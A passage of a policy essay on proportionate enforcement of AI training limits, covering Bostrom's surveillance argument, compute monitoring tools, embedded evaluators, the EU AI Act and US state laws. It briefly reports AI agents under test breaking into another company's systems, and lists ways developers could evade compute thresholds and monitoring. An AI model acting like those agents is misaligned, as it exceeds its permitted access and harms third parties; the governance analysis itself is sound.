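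The council could take account of the difference by giving extra weight to harm done to innocent people. Suppose 40 of the 50 units of harm from inspections fall on households that never broke the rule, and the council triples the weight of those 40. The total harm rises to 130. At the original benefits, the broad rule with inspectors is then worse than having no rule, since 117 − 130 is −13. With tenfold benefits, it is worth 1,040 and is still the best option. Giving extra weight to bystanders therefore means that a harsh means needs larger benefits to justify it, but large enough benefits still can.

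After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police looked for undercover terrorists by screening the records of millions of people for a profile that included being male, aged 18 to 40, a student and Muslim. In 2006 the Constitutional Court ruled that the police may screen data in this way only if there is a concrete danger to something as important as a person's life, and that a general threat of terrorism is not enough. It considered the intrusion more serious because the search covered so many people who had given no reason for suspicion. Gorzoni, in *Structuring balancing within rational standards*, uses a data-screening decision to test Alexy's formula. The Court's ruling fits the formula well, because the number of innocent people raises the intensity of the intrusion and requiring a concrete danger means requiring reliable evidence.

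### A world that cannot tolerate violations

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) describes a situation in which even these limits might have to be set aside. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but it cannot put a ball back once it has drawn it.

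His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Among billions of people, some would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so and could not be deterred. That would be about eight thousand people.
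2. Nobody could keep the method secret for long, because other scientists would rediscover it.
3. Governments could not remove the materials, since glass and metal are everywhere.
4. Changing people's attitudes would not help enough. He guesses that halving the number of such people might reduce this type of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows how few of them it would take.
5. States would therefore need to notice and stop anyone who began to prepare an attack.

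To show what this could involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", a name he says is deliberately Orwellian. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, and its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers. If the software detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the recording and may speak to the wearer or send the police or a drone. The system blurs intimate parts of the body, and software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

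He reckons that if the system cost about US$140 per person per year, it could cover everybody for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. With the 2019 population, that would be around $1.1 trillion a year. He adds that it might save money by nearly eliminating many crimes. But he assumes the $140 figure rather than estimating it from a design. It also includes only equipment and staff, and leaves out the main burden, which would be living under constant observation.

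The example is powerful because it rules out under-enforcement. Societies put up with some unsolved murders because more surveillance would be worse. If every violation destroyed a city, they would have to prevent all but a few. Narrowing the norm would not help either, since nobody wants to permit the destruction of cities. Societies would therefore have to choose between intrusive means and disaster.

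Bostrom also has an answer to Alexy's demand for better evidence. A dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, so a society that waited for good evidence would start too late. It could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom admits this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government might switch the system on. He suggests designs in which several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could see the data.

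Bostrom claims less than readers sometimes think. He regards the existence of a black ball as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that there is none. He says the hypothesis gives us a pro tanto reason, one that other reasons could outweigh, for more surveillance and stronger global governance. The strength of that reason, he says, is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of these measures and doesn't judge whether they would be good on balance. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critic who had presented surveillance as Bostrom's cure for everything conceded that this was sloppy.

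### Lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argues in *The totalitarian threat* that people who want a world government to protect them from other catastrophes could be preparing the way for a greater one, a lasting totalitarian world government. He had noted on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and China moved towards a more normal life after Mao. But a world government would have no free neighbours to inspire its subjects, and modern surveillance could help it to suppress any opposition. In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

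Caplan admits that his figure involves guesswork. *Stable totalitarianism* presents the risk as lower, because a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and each step seems unlikely. But Bostrom's proposals would make some of these steps easier. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and that even a higher risk of tyranny could be worth accepting. Both claims could be true, but he gives no estimate that would show whether either is.

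The calculation with tenfold benefits wrongly assumed that inspections do the same harm however much is at stake. As the danger of tyranny shows, means powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe may be powerful enough to cause one. If sending in inspectors carried a 3 per cent chance of a disaster worth 10,000 units, their expected harm would rise by 300. The broad rule with inspectors would then fall from 1,120 to 820, below the 895 of the narrow rule with mild enforcement. Larger stakes therefore do not automatically favour harsher means, because those means can also increase the expected harm.

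### Very small probabilities

Someone who allows harsher means for larger expected benefits also has to trust estimates that nobody can check. Suppose an expert puts the chance that an unmonitored technology will kill all eight billion people at one in a million. The expected number of deaths is 8,000. If the expert is wrong by a factor of a hundred, it could be 80 or 800,000. These figures would justify very different policies, and we can't use past disasters to check which is right, because an event like this has never happened.

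Bostrom gives a good example of how such estimates fail. Scientists predicted that the American "Castle Bravo" nuclear test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom concludes that a danger may be much greater than estimated if the calculation has a hidden flaw.

The designers of a surveillance system might calculate that the chance of serious abuse is one in a million. But if there is one chance in a hundred that their analysis is wrong, and one chance in ten of abuse if it is, the overall risk is at least one in a thousand. The possibility of such errors is a reason to take unlikely disasters seriously, but not to give more weight to the disaster the government is trying to prevent than to the one it might cause.

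It also matters how many people would be willing to cause the disaster. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe. Bostrom's argument requires only a few such people, so the objection does not refute it, but his figure of one in a million is also a guess. If the number were small enough and each person could destroy only one city, a less thorough system could be enough.

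### High stakes and necessity

Bostrom's own examples show that the means needed to prevent a disaster depend on more than its size. He imagines a world in which greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees, which would be at least as bad as losing many cities. But dangerous emissions take time to build up, states can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape. He concludes that such a world would not need more intensive surveillance, though it would need an institution that could make every state do its part. Constant surveillance is necessary only where one or a few undetected acts would be disastrous and people could prepare them almost anywhere.

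Most real dangers could probably be controlled without watching everybody. A person who wants to make a dangerous virus, for example, may need a machine that assembles DNA. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could provide this as a service, so nobody else would need to own one. He also recommends background checks for people who work in certain laboratories. Both measures would burden some scientists but almost nobody else. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones are. If it worked, governments could restrict those areas instead of monitoring everyone.

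Bostrom mentions milder versions of his system even for a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear the tags. If a government has only unreliable indicators that someone might attack, it could keep that person away from the necessary equipment instead of locking them up. He says that whether this would be enough depends on the details of the scenario.

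## Monitoring and inspection of AI development

A regulator could enforce the training ban with tools ranging from a form the developer fills in to a search of a private garage. How intrusive a tool is depends on its depth (how much it reveals about each company it covers) and its breadth (how many people it covers who have done nothing wrong). The tools below run roughly from least to most intrusive, but depth and breadth do not always increase together.

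### Reports and whistleblowers

The mildest tool is a report in which a developer describes its own models and training. It covers only the developer and exposes only what the developer includes. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the rules in the European Union and the United States relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them. The American rules were in an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

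A developer's own reports miss whatever the developer leaves out or misjudges. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models with a private version and with internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also said the public report understated how fast Anthropic's development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

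Employees often know things that reporting forms don't cover, such as whether a manager ignored a warning. A whistleblower channel lets them tell a regulator or an outside expert. It reveals nothing about a developer who works alone, and little about a team whose members all approve of what they are doing. It can also expose confidential plans and the names of colleagues who did nothing wrong. In 2025, California passed a law that protects some employees of large AI developers when they report catastrophic risks.

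Legal protection may not be enough to make people speak. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report. Such fear makes the channel less useful, whoever is right about the dismissals.

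### Cloud customers and chips

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, companies that let customers use their data centres over the internet. For billing and fraud detection, providers already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. A rule could also require providers to check identities, as banks do, so that they know who owns each customer and what the computing is for. The revoked American order required such checks for foreign customers. Ansari thinks wider checks would take some engineering but no new research.

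These records show how much computing a customer does, but not directly its purpose. In cooperative tests, software classifiers recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Even that accuracy produces many false alarms when training is rare. If 50 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs are AI training, and the software classifies both kinds of job with 95 per cent accuracy, it will flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs. Half the flagged jobs may therefore be other work, such as climate or stock market modelling.

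A provider could expose less about its customers by counting only their chip-hours, without looking at their data or code, and raising an alert when a customer approached the threshold. But a customer could split a run between several providers, and a developer using its own chips would not appear in any provider's records.

Registering chips would close part of this gap. Scher and colleagues want a register of chips and their owners. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, so chips could be registered as they leave the factory. Checking that a chip is still where its owner says is fairly simple in principle. A trusted server sends the chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that returns within ten milliseconds must have come from within about 1,500 kilometres of the server.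 Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version of this check as near-term.

A register and a location check cover everyone who owns an advanced chip, but they show only who has it and where, so they would miss a forbidden run on registered chips. To catch such runs, designers have proposed meters inside the chips that count operations. H100s already contain counters, but they were built for debugging and an owner could tamper with them. Nobody has a working prototype of a secure meter. Some designs would also let an authority disable the chip remotely, which raises separate problems.

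### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the machines and examine the records of what ran on them. Ansari lists this among the tools governments could use today, because it needs no new technology. But it takes a lot of labour, and inspectors see only what is there on the day they visit.

Inspectors also have to know which sites to visit. Power use can help them find very large sites, but training the BLOOM language model used only about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, less than a sixtieth of the 10 megawatts that satellites reliably detect. An electricity company would notice such a customer but could not tell from the meter alone whether the computers were training an AI or simulating molecules. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

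The more thoroughly inspectors check a training run, the more they learn about lawful work. In one proposed method, the developer saves the model's parameters at intervals during training. An inspector picks two saved versions, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result matches the later one. This requires access to the parameters and the data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. In a shared data centre, an inspector might also see the work of customers nobody suspects.

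Better technology could reduce this exposure. Some chips have a sealed area that can certify what a program did without showing the program, so a developer might one day prove that a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP and reveal nothing else. In April 2026, the versions for AI chips still could not cover work spread over several chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Until they can, a government that wants reliable checks has to accept more exposure.

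### Evaluators inside the companies

Inspectors who measure the use of computing power learn little about how a model behaves, and testing the finished model may come too late. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that much depends on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

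Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to that of its employees. They replace a much weaker arrangement, like the one under which METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

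OpenAI's pilot, which it announced on 16 November with four organisations, is more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work there for four months and may publicly describe the limits it faced. OpenAI can withhold information from the team on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees the team may speak to, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported. If an employee not on the approved list contacts the team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report. This rule makes the evaluators far less useful to a whistleblower.

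In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects its relationships with the evaluators to deepen.

Before the embedding scheme, access to Anthropic had already allowed METR to assess the company's progress. After about eleven weeks of work on data and interviews, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish,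 one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

He has a point about the second danger, since a monitoring scheme that spread better training methods would undermine its own purpose. But this is a stronger reason to withhold details from the public than from a regulator bound to secrecy.

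Evaluators of this kind see more than any inspector of machines, but they burden few people. They learn about a company's plans, its unreleased models and its employees' opinions, and employees may have less choice about this than their employer does. The companies also want protection. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, in talks with evaluators, they discussed having staff observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The arrangements cover only developers that volunteer, and they are not coercive in themselves, since METR can publish an alarming finding but cannot stop a training run.

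### Private computers and research

The most far-reaching monitoring tools exist only as proposals. One would check computers outside registered data centres, for instance by searching homes and offices for unmonitored chips. The case for it becomes stronger as developers learn to train models over ordinary internet connections, because monitoring large data centres is not enough if many small groups of chips can act as one large cluster. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents.

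Such searches would cover gamers, film studios and universities, nearly all of them innocent. They would probably also miss many violations, because a forbidden run can use ordinary computers. A search also reveals everything else on the computer, including private letters and medical records, unless the method excludes them. Germany's Constitutional Court treated a data search as more intrusive when it covered more innocent people, and these searches could cover many millions.

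Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that would make dangerous training cheaper. Enforcing this would extend monitoring further, because someone would have to read papers and code, and perhaps drafts and messages between colleagues. A better training method may begin as a few lines on a whiteboard, so officials would miss a good deal unless they watched scientists very closely. Watching them that closely would also expose many lawful ideas, because the same mathematics can make a medical model cheaper to train.

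### Counting compute instead of danger

Regulators want to prevent dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to escape human control. The training ban instead forbids training runs that use large amounts of computation, which is easier to observe. The need to observe violations has therefore already shaped what the norm requires, before anyone objects to a harsh means of enforcement.

There are good reasons to measure compute instead of capability. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, explain that compute is physical, has a concentrated supply chain and tends to increase with capability. Capability tests are less dependable, because small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result and nobody can list every way a model might do harm. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*,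 call compute a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk. They value it because officials can apply it before a dangerous model exists, whereas a capability test requires a model to test.

But the proxy makes mistakes in both directions. A company that trains a huge model to forecast the weather breaks the ban even if the model can do nothing else. Meanwhile a developer can stay below the threshold and still produce something dangerous. Ansari describes four ways, which he takes from Pistillo and Villalobos:

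- The developer fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it a little further for a new purpose.
- It transfers abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, for example by training the small model on the large one's answers.
- It trains a model below the threshold and then enlarges it.
- It gives a finished model more computing time for each answer, so that the improvement comes from inference and not from training.

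A rule could close some of these gaps by also counting the compute used to train the original model, but the regulator would then have to trace where every model came from.

The harm from a mistake depends on how the rule uses the proxy. Some researchers regard a compute threshold as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Under such a rule, the weather company has to answer questions and submit to tests but can then continue, whereas the training ban makes it stop. A crude proxy is therefore much easier to defend as a basis for examination than as a basis for prohibition, though the filter still misses dangerous models below the threshold.

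METR's work at Anthropic suggests that training compute may be becoming a worse proxy for capabilities. Since October 2025, scores on an index of capabilities have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR was confident that the growth of training compute had not sped up in the same way. A regulator who monitored only compute would have missed the acceleration. The finding concerns one company, and most of the evidence is secret, but it fits the worry that better methods can replace more chips.

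### How a threshold ages

Developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of capability. If the requirement falls by a constant factor every year, the time until it has fallen a thousandfold is:

years = log(1,000) ÷ log(yearly factor)

If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 3 each year, a thousandfold fall takes about 6.3 years. If it falls by a factor of 6, it takes about 3.9. Both factors are rough estimates that Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, gave as of December 2025, and the gap between them is one sign of how uncertain the rate is. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Its range was five to fourteen months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. At the slowest of these rates, a thousandfold fall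 would take nearly twelve years.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^24 FLOP to reach today, and the aim is to stop anyone from ever reaching it without permission. The threshold must then fall as fast as the compute the capability requires. The table shows how long a single H100 would take at full speed.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, falling 3 times a year | Time on one H100 | FLOP needed, falling 6 times a year | Time on one H100 |
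|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 32 years | 10^24 | 32 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.5 years | 2.8 × 10^22 | 11 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 5 months | 7.7 × 10^20 | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 16 days | 2.1 × 10^19 | 6 hours |

Real training is slower, because chips rarely reach full speed and a single chip may not have enough memory. Improvements found on large runs may also help less on small ones, in which case small computers would become capable of dangerous training later than the table suggests. But the number of chips needed is clearly falling, so the regulator, which now needs to watch people with thousands of chips, might need to watch people with a single chip within a few years.

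The limit of sixteen unmonitored chips would become less effective in the same way. If a forbidden run needed a thousandth of the computing power it needs now, the limit would have to fall to 0.016 of an H100, roughly the computing power of a games console, to keep the run as slow as it is under the current limit.

Revising the threshold keeps it accurate but does not reduce the number of people it covers. Scholefield and colleagues mention one proposal to review it yearly and another to review it every couple of months. With a yearly factor of 6, a threshold revised once a year is six times too high just before each revision, while one revised every two months is only about 35 per cent too high. But because a training run can last for months, frequent revisions might make a run that was lawful when it began unlawful before it ended, unless the rule exempted runs already under way.

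Leaving the threshold unchanged causes a different problem, because the rule would still look strict but would come to permit what it was meant to prevent. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer who uses just under 10^24 FLOP four years from now will get the capability that takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today.

### When to narrow the aim

At some point the regulator would have to search homes to achieve its original aim. If such searches are impermissible, the argument from means suggests narrowing the norm, perhaps by keeping the threshold at 10^24 and leaving smaller runs unregulated. Whether this is right depends on the conditions that the immigration and privacy cases suggested.

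Some dangers may allow better means of enforcement. If a government worries that a model could help someone make a virus, it can monitor companies that synthesize DNA, as Bostrom suggests, instead of everyone who owns a computer. It would then not need to narrow its aim. No such alternative seems to exist for a model that could cause a disaster through the internet alone.

Under-enforcement could also be unfair. Suppose a government lowered the threshold to 10^21 FLOP but inspected only large data centres. Students and hobbyists who obeyed the rule would give up harmless projects while others ignored it, and officials could prosecute almost any offender they disliked. A higher threshold would fix this, since most projects between the two thresholds are not dangerous. The ban on abuse images is different because every violation does harm.

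The hardest condition to meet is that the narrower norm must still serve the original aim. It can if the main danger comes from the first models with a new ability. For example, an AI that finds flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has used a similar AI to repair them. A rule for the largest developers could give defenders time to make those repairs, and it would matter less if a smaller group built the same thing three years later. But if a single uncontrolled model could destroy a city at any time, a rule that exempts small training runs would only postpone the disaster. A government that narrowed its aim would then be accepting that risk, and it should say so openly.

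A government could also forbid anyone to release a model they know to be dangerous, whatever its size, while monitoring only large training runs. Most violations involving small models would go undetected until they did harm, but developers could not claim afterwards that staying below the 10^24 threshold had made a reckless act permissible.

### Whether watching a few firms now avoids watching everyone later

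Supporters of monitoring argue persuasively that it need not involve mass surveillance. Only a few companies can train the most capable models today, so a government can supervise those companies without entering anyone's home. If it waits until the same models run on home computers, it may have to choose between broad surveillance and no protection. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that effective intervention may be possible for only a few years.

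The reply is plausible, but early monitoring does not by itself stop the fall in the compute needed. It might slow the fall if it also slowed the large companies, which do much of the research. If the compute needed fell threefold each year instead of sixfold, a thousandfold fall would take 6.3 years instead of 3.9. The extra two and a half years or so could be very valuable if defenders used them to repair software or learn to control more capable models. Otherwise, monitoring would only delay the demand for broad surveillance.

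The monitoring would also have to use tools that exist. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure meters, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another 4 years, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, it would have fallen at least 400-fold by then. By the time meters designed to catch today's dangerous runs were in wide use, much smaller runs would be dangerous. Inspections, cloud records and embedded evaluators could start much sooner.

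Some early monitoring tools would also make later surveillance easier. A later government could turn a meter in every chip into a system for searching homes just by lowering the alarm threshold, whereas it could not readily do this with a team of evaluators at Anthropic. Such a meter resembles the system that Bostrom feared a later government might switch on. Someone who supports early monitoring to avoid mass surveillance therefore has a reason to prefer deep access to a few companies over shallow access to everybody's chips.

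In-depth inspection of AI developers has so far been voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and set most of the terms, and a developer that wanted to hide something could decline to take part. METR's findings suggest that a small team inside one company can discover things that counting chips would miss, but they do not yet show that such a team can prevent anything.

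## Licences, penalties and bans on AI development

Unlike an outside evaluator, a government can make a developer act. It can fine developers that break a rule, require them to get a licence before they start, or ban some kinds of development. For the training of general-purpose models, current laws rely mostly on disclosure and fines, while licences and bans exist mainly in proposals.

### The European Union's powers

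The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a class that includes those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model reaches that threshold, but does not need a licence to train it.

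The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its main powers, which form a rough ladder:

1. It can ask a provider for documents and information.
2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the law firm CMS, draft rules for these evaluations covered access to source code, model weights (the parameters) and the computers that host the model.
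3. It can tell the provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a risk.
4. It can have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can enforce every step with fines. A provider that breaks the rules, gives false information or ignores a measure, whether on purpose or through negligence, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the €15 million limit is 15 per cent of turnover, so the Commission has to be more careful with small providers if its fines are to be proportionate.

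The Commission began with the mildest power, requesting information. It sent its first requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies contacted.

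In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations' systems, a spokesman for the Commission said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Public reports up to the beginning of December mention no recall or fine for a general-purpose model. Models already on the market before August 2025 come under full enforcement only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

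The Act requires proportionality, though not equally at every step. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request measures only "where necessary and appropriate", and it may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. It can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". This resembles Alexy's rule that a heavier interference needs more reliable evidence. But the article does not attach this condition to the harsher measures of withdrawal and recall. A provider facing either of these has to rely on the words "necessary and appropriate" and on the principle of proportionality that applies to all EU action. For instance, a recall would not be necessary if blocking one dangerous feature would remove the risk.

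Providers also have procedural rights, which matter because the Commission investigates, decides and punishes. A passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes these rights as a safeguard. Officials must give exact grounds for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. In proceedings that may end in a fine, providers can see the Commission's file and answer its preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A court can review the result.

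The Commission's strongest measures affect only the European market. A developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep training its successor in California. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report the analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. But the EU has more power over developers than most of the world does. Of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, none of which has a frontier developer of its own, only the EU had a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Just 22 per cent of the provisions they found across the twenty were binding law.

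Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps. It can act against much of the supply through a few app stores without searching anyone's phone, just as Connecticut could have regulated contraceptive sales by visiting shops. Some people will still run such software at home, but as with the sharing of abuse images, that is no reason to narrow the ban.

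### Laws for large developers

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*), and the White House accord is voluntary, so states have written many of the binding rules.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law provides no matching penalty for smaller frontier developers, but they have some of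 the same duties, which can still bind them on Hughes's view.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set those limits at $10 million and $30 million, and it prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this prohibition, so the final law has a narrower norm as well as lower penalties. Illinois has added a law on audits. An audit gives the public more assurance than a company's own account if the auditor is independent and can see the evidence.

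These laws are easy to enforce because they apply to a handful of companies and require them to send documents to the state. An official can see from a desk that a report is missing, but not that a company has broken the training ban. The penalties can also be small. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's revenue, but a public finding that it lied about safety could do it far more harm through lost customers and trust.

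The laws leave four large gaps:

- A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing escapes the duties that depend on revenue.
- Unless California lowers its threshold of 10^26, more and more capable models will fall below it as training methods improve.
- California requires no reports of near misses and has no way to combine related incidents that are each too minor to report. Schwab and colleagues take both criticisms from a comparison with EU law.
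- A developer may comply by describing a weak safety plan accurately and then following it. Neither state forbids it to build a dangerous model.

A legislature could easily close the first gap by counting money spent on computing as well as revenue. Closing the last gap requires a different kind of norm, such as a licence or a ban.

### Who has to prove what

A developer in California may train a model without asking for permission. If training required a licence, the developer would have to wait until a regulator was satisfied, so a missing or inconclusive test would count against the developer.

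Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about this burden of proof. Luca Righetti, who studies tests of AI capabilities, assumes that policymakers would have to prove a model is dangerous to justify a pause. He suggests tests clear enough to persuade the public, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed their own treaty, instead want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

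Miotti and Wasil's rule is better suited to irreversible harms, but it may be impossible to satisfy. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If no existing test can establish safety, a licence that requires proof of it is a ban in practice, and its supporters have to defend it as a ban. Scholefield and colleagues recommend milder oversight above a compute threshold. A network of national safety institutes would oversee audits of the model and of the company's security, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

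The threshold matters at least as much as the test. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds for regulation between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. The lowest is a hundred thousandth of California's, so a licence required at that level would cover a great many university projects that California's threshold excludes.

### The draft treaty's norms

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines a licence with a ban. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first submit all its code and data and may use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing at the training site. A French university training a model with 10^23 FLOP would need American and Chinese approval. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception for a use such as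 medicine or self-driving cars. It also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, so that people can't improve older models instead.

The training ban is itself a means of preventing superintelligence, which the draft's first article forbids. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit what models can do than the compute used to train them. The draft still treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This simplifies enforcement, but a company that secretly trained a large weather model would count as trying to build a machine that could destroy humanity.

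Several other prohibitions exist mainly or only to make the training ban enforceable:

| Prohibition | How it helps | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping more than sixteen H100s' worth of chips outside a declared facility | Secret training becomes too slow | Universities, film studios and small cloud companies |
| Selling AI chips to countries outside the treaty | Chips stay where inspectors can go | People and companies in those countries |
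| Research on training across scattered computers | Large runs stay in large data centres | AI researchers |
| Research on more efficient AI chips and on making them | Hidden data centres stay large and use much power | Chip engineers and everyone who pays for computing |
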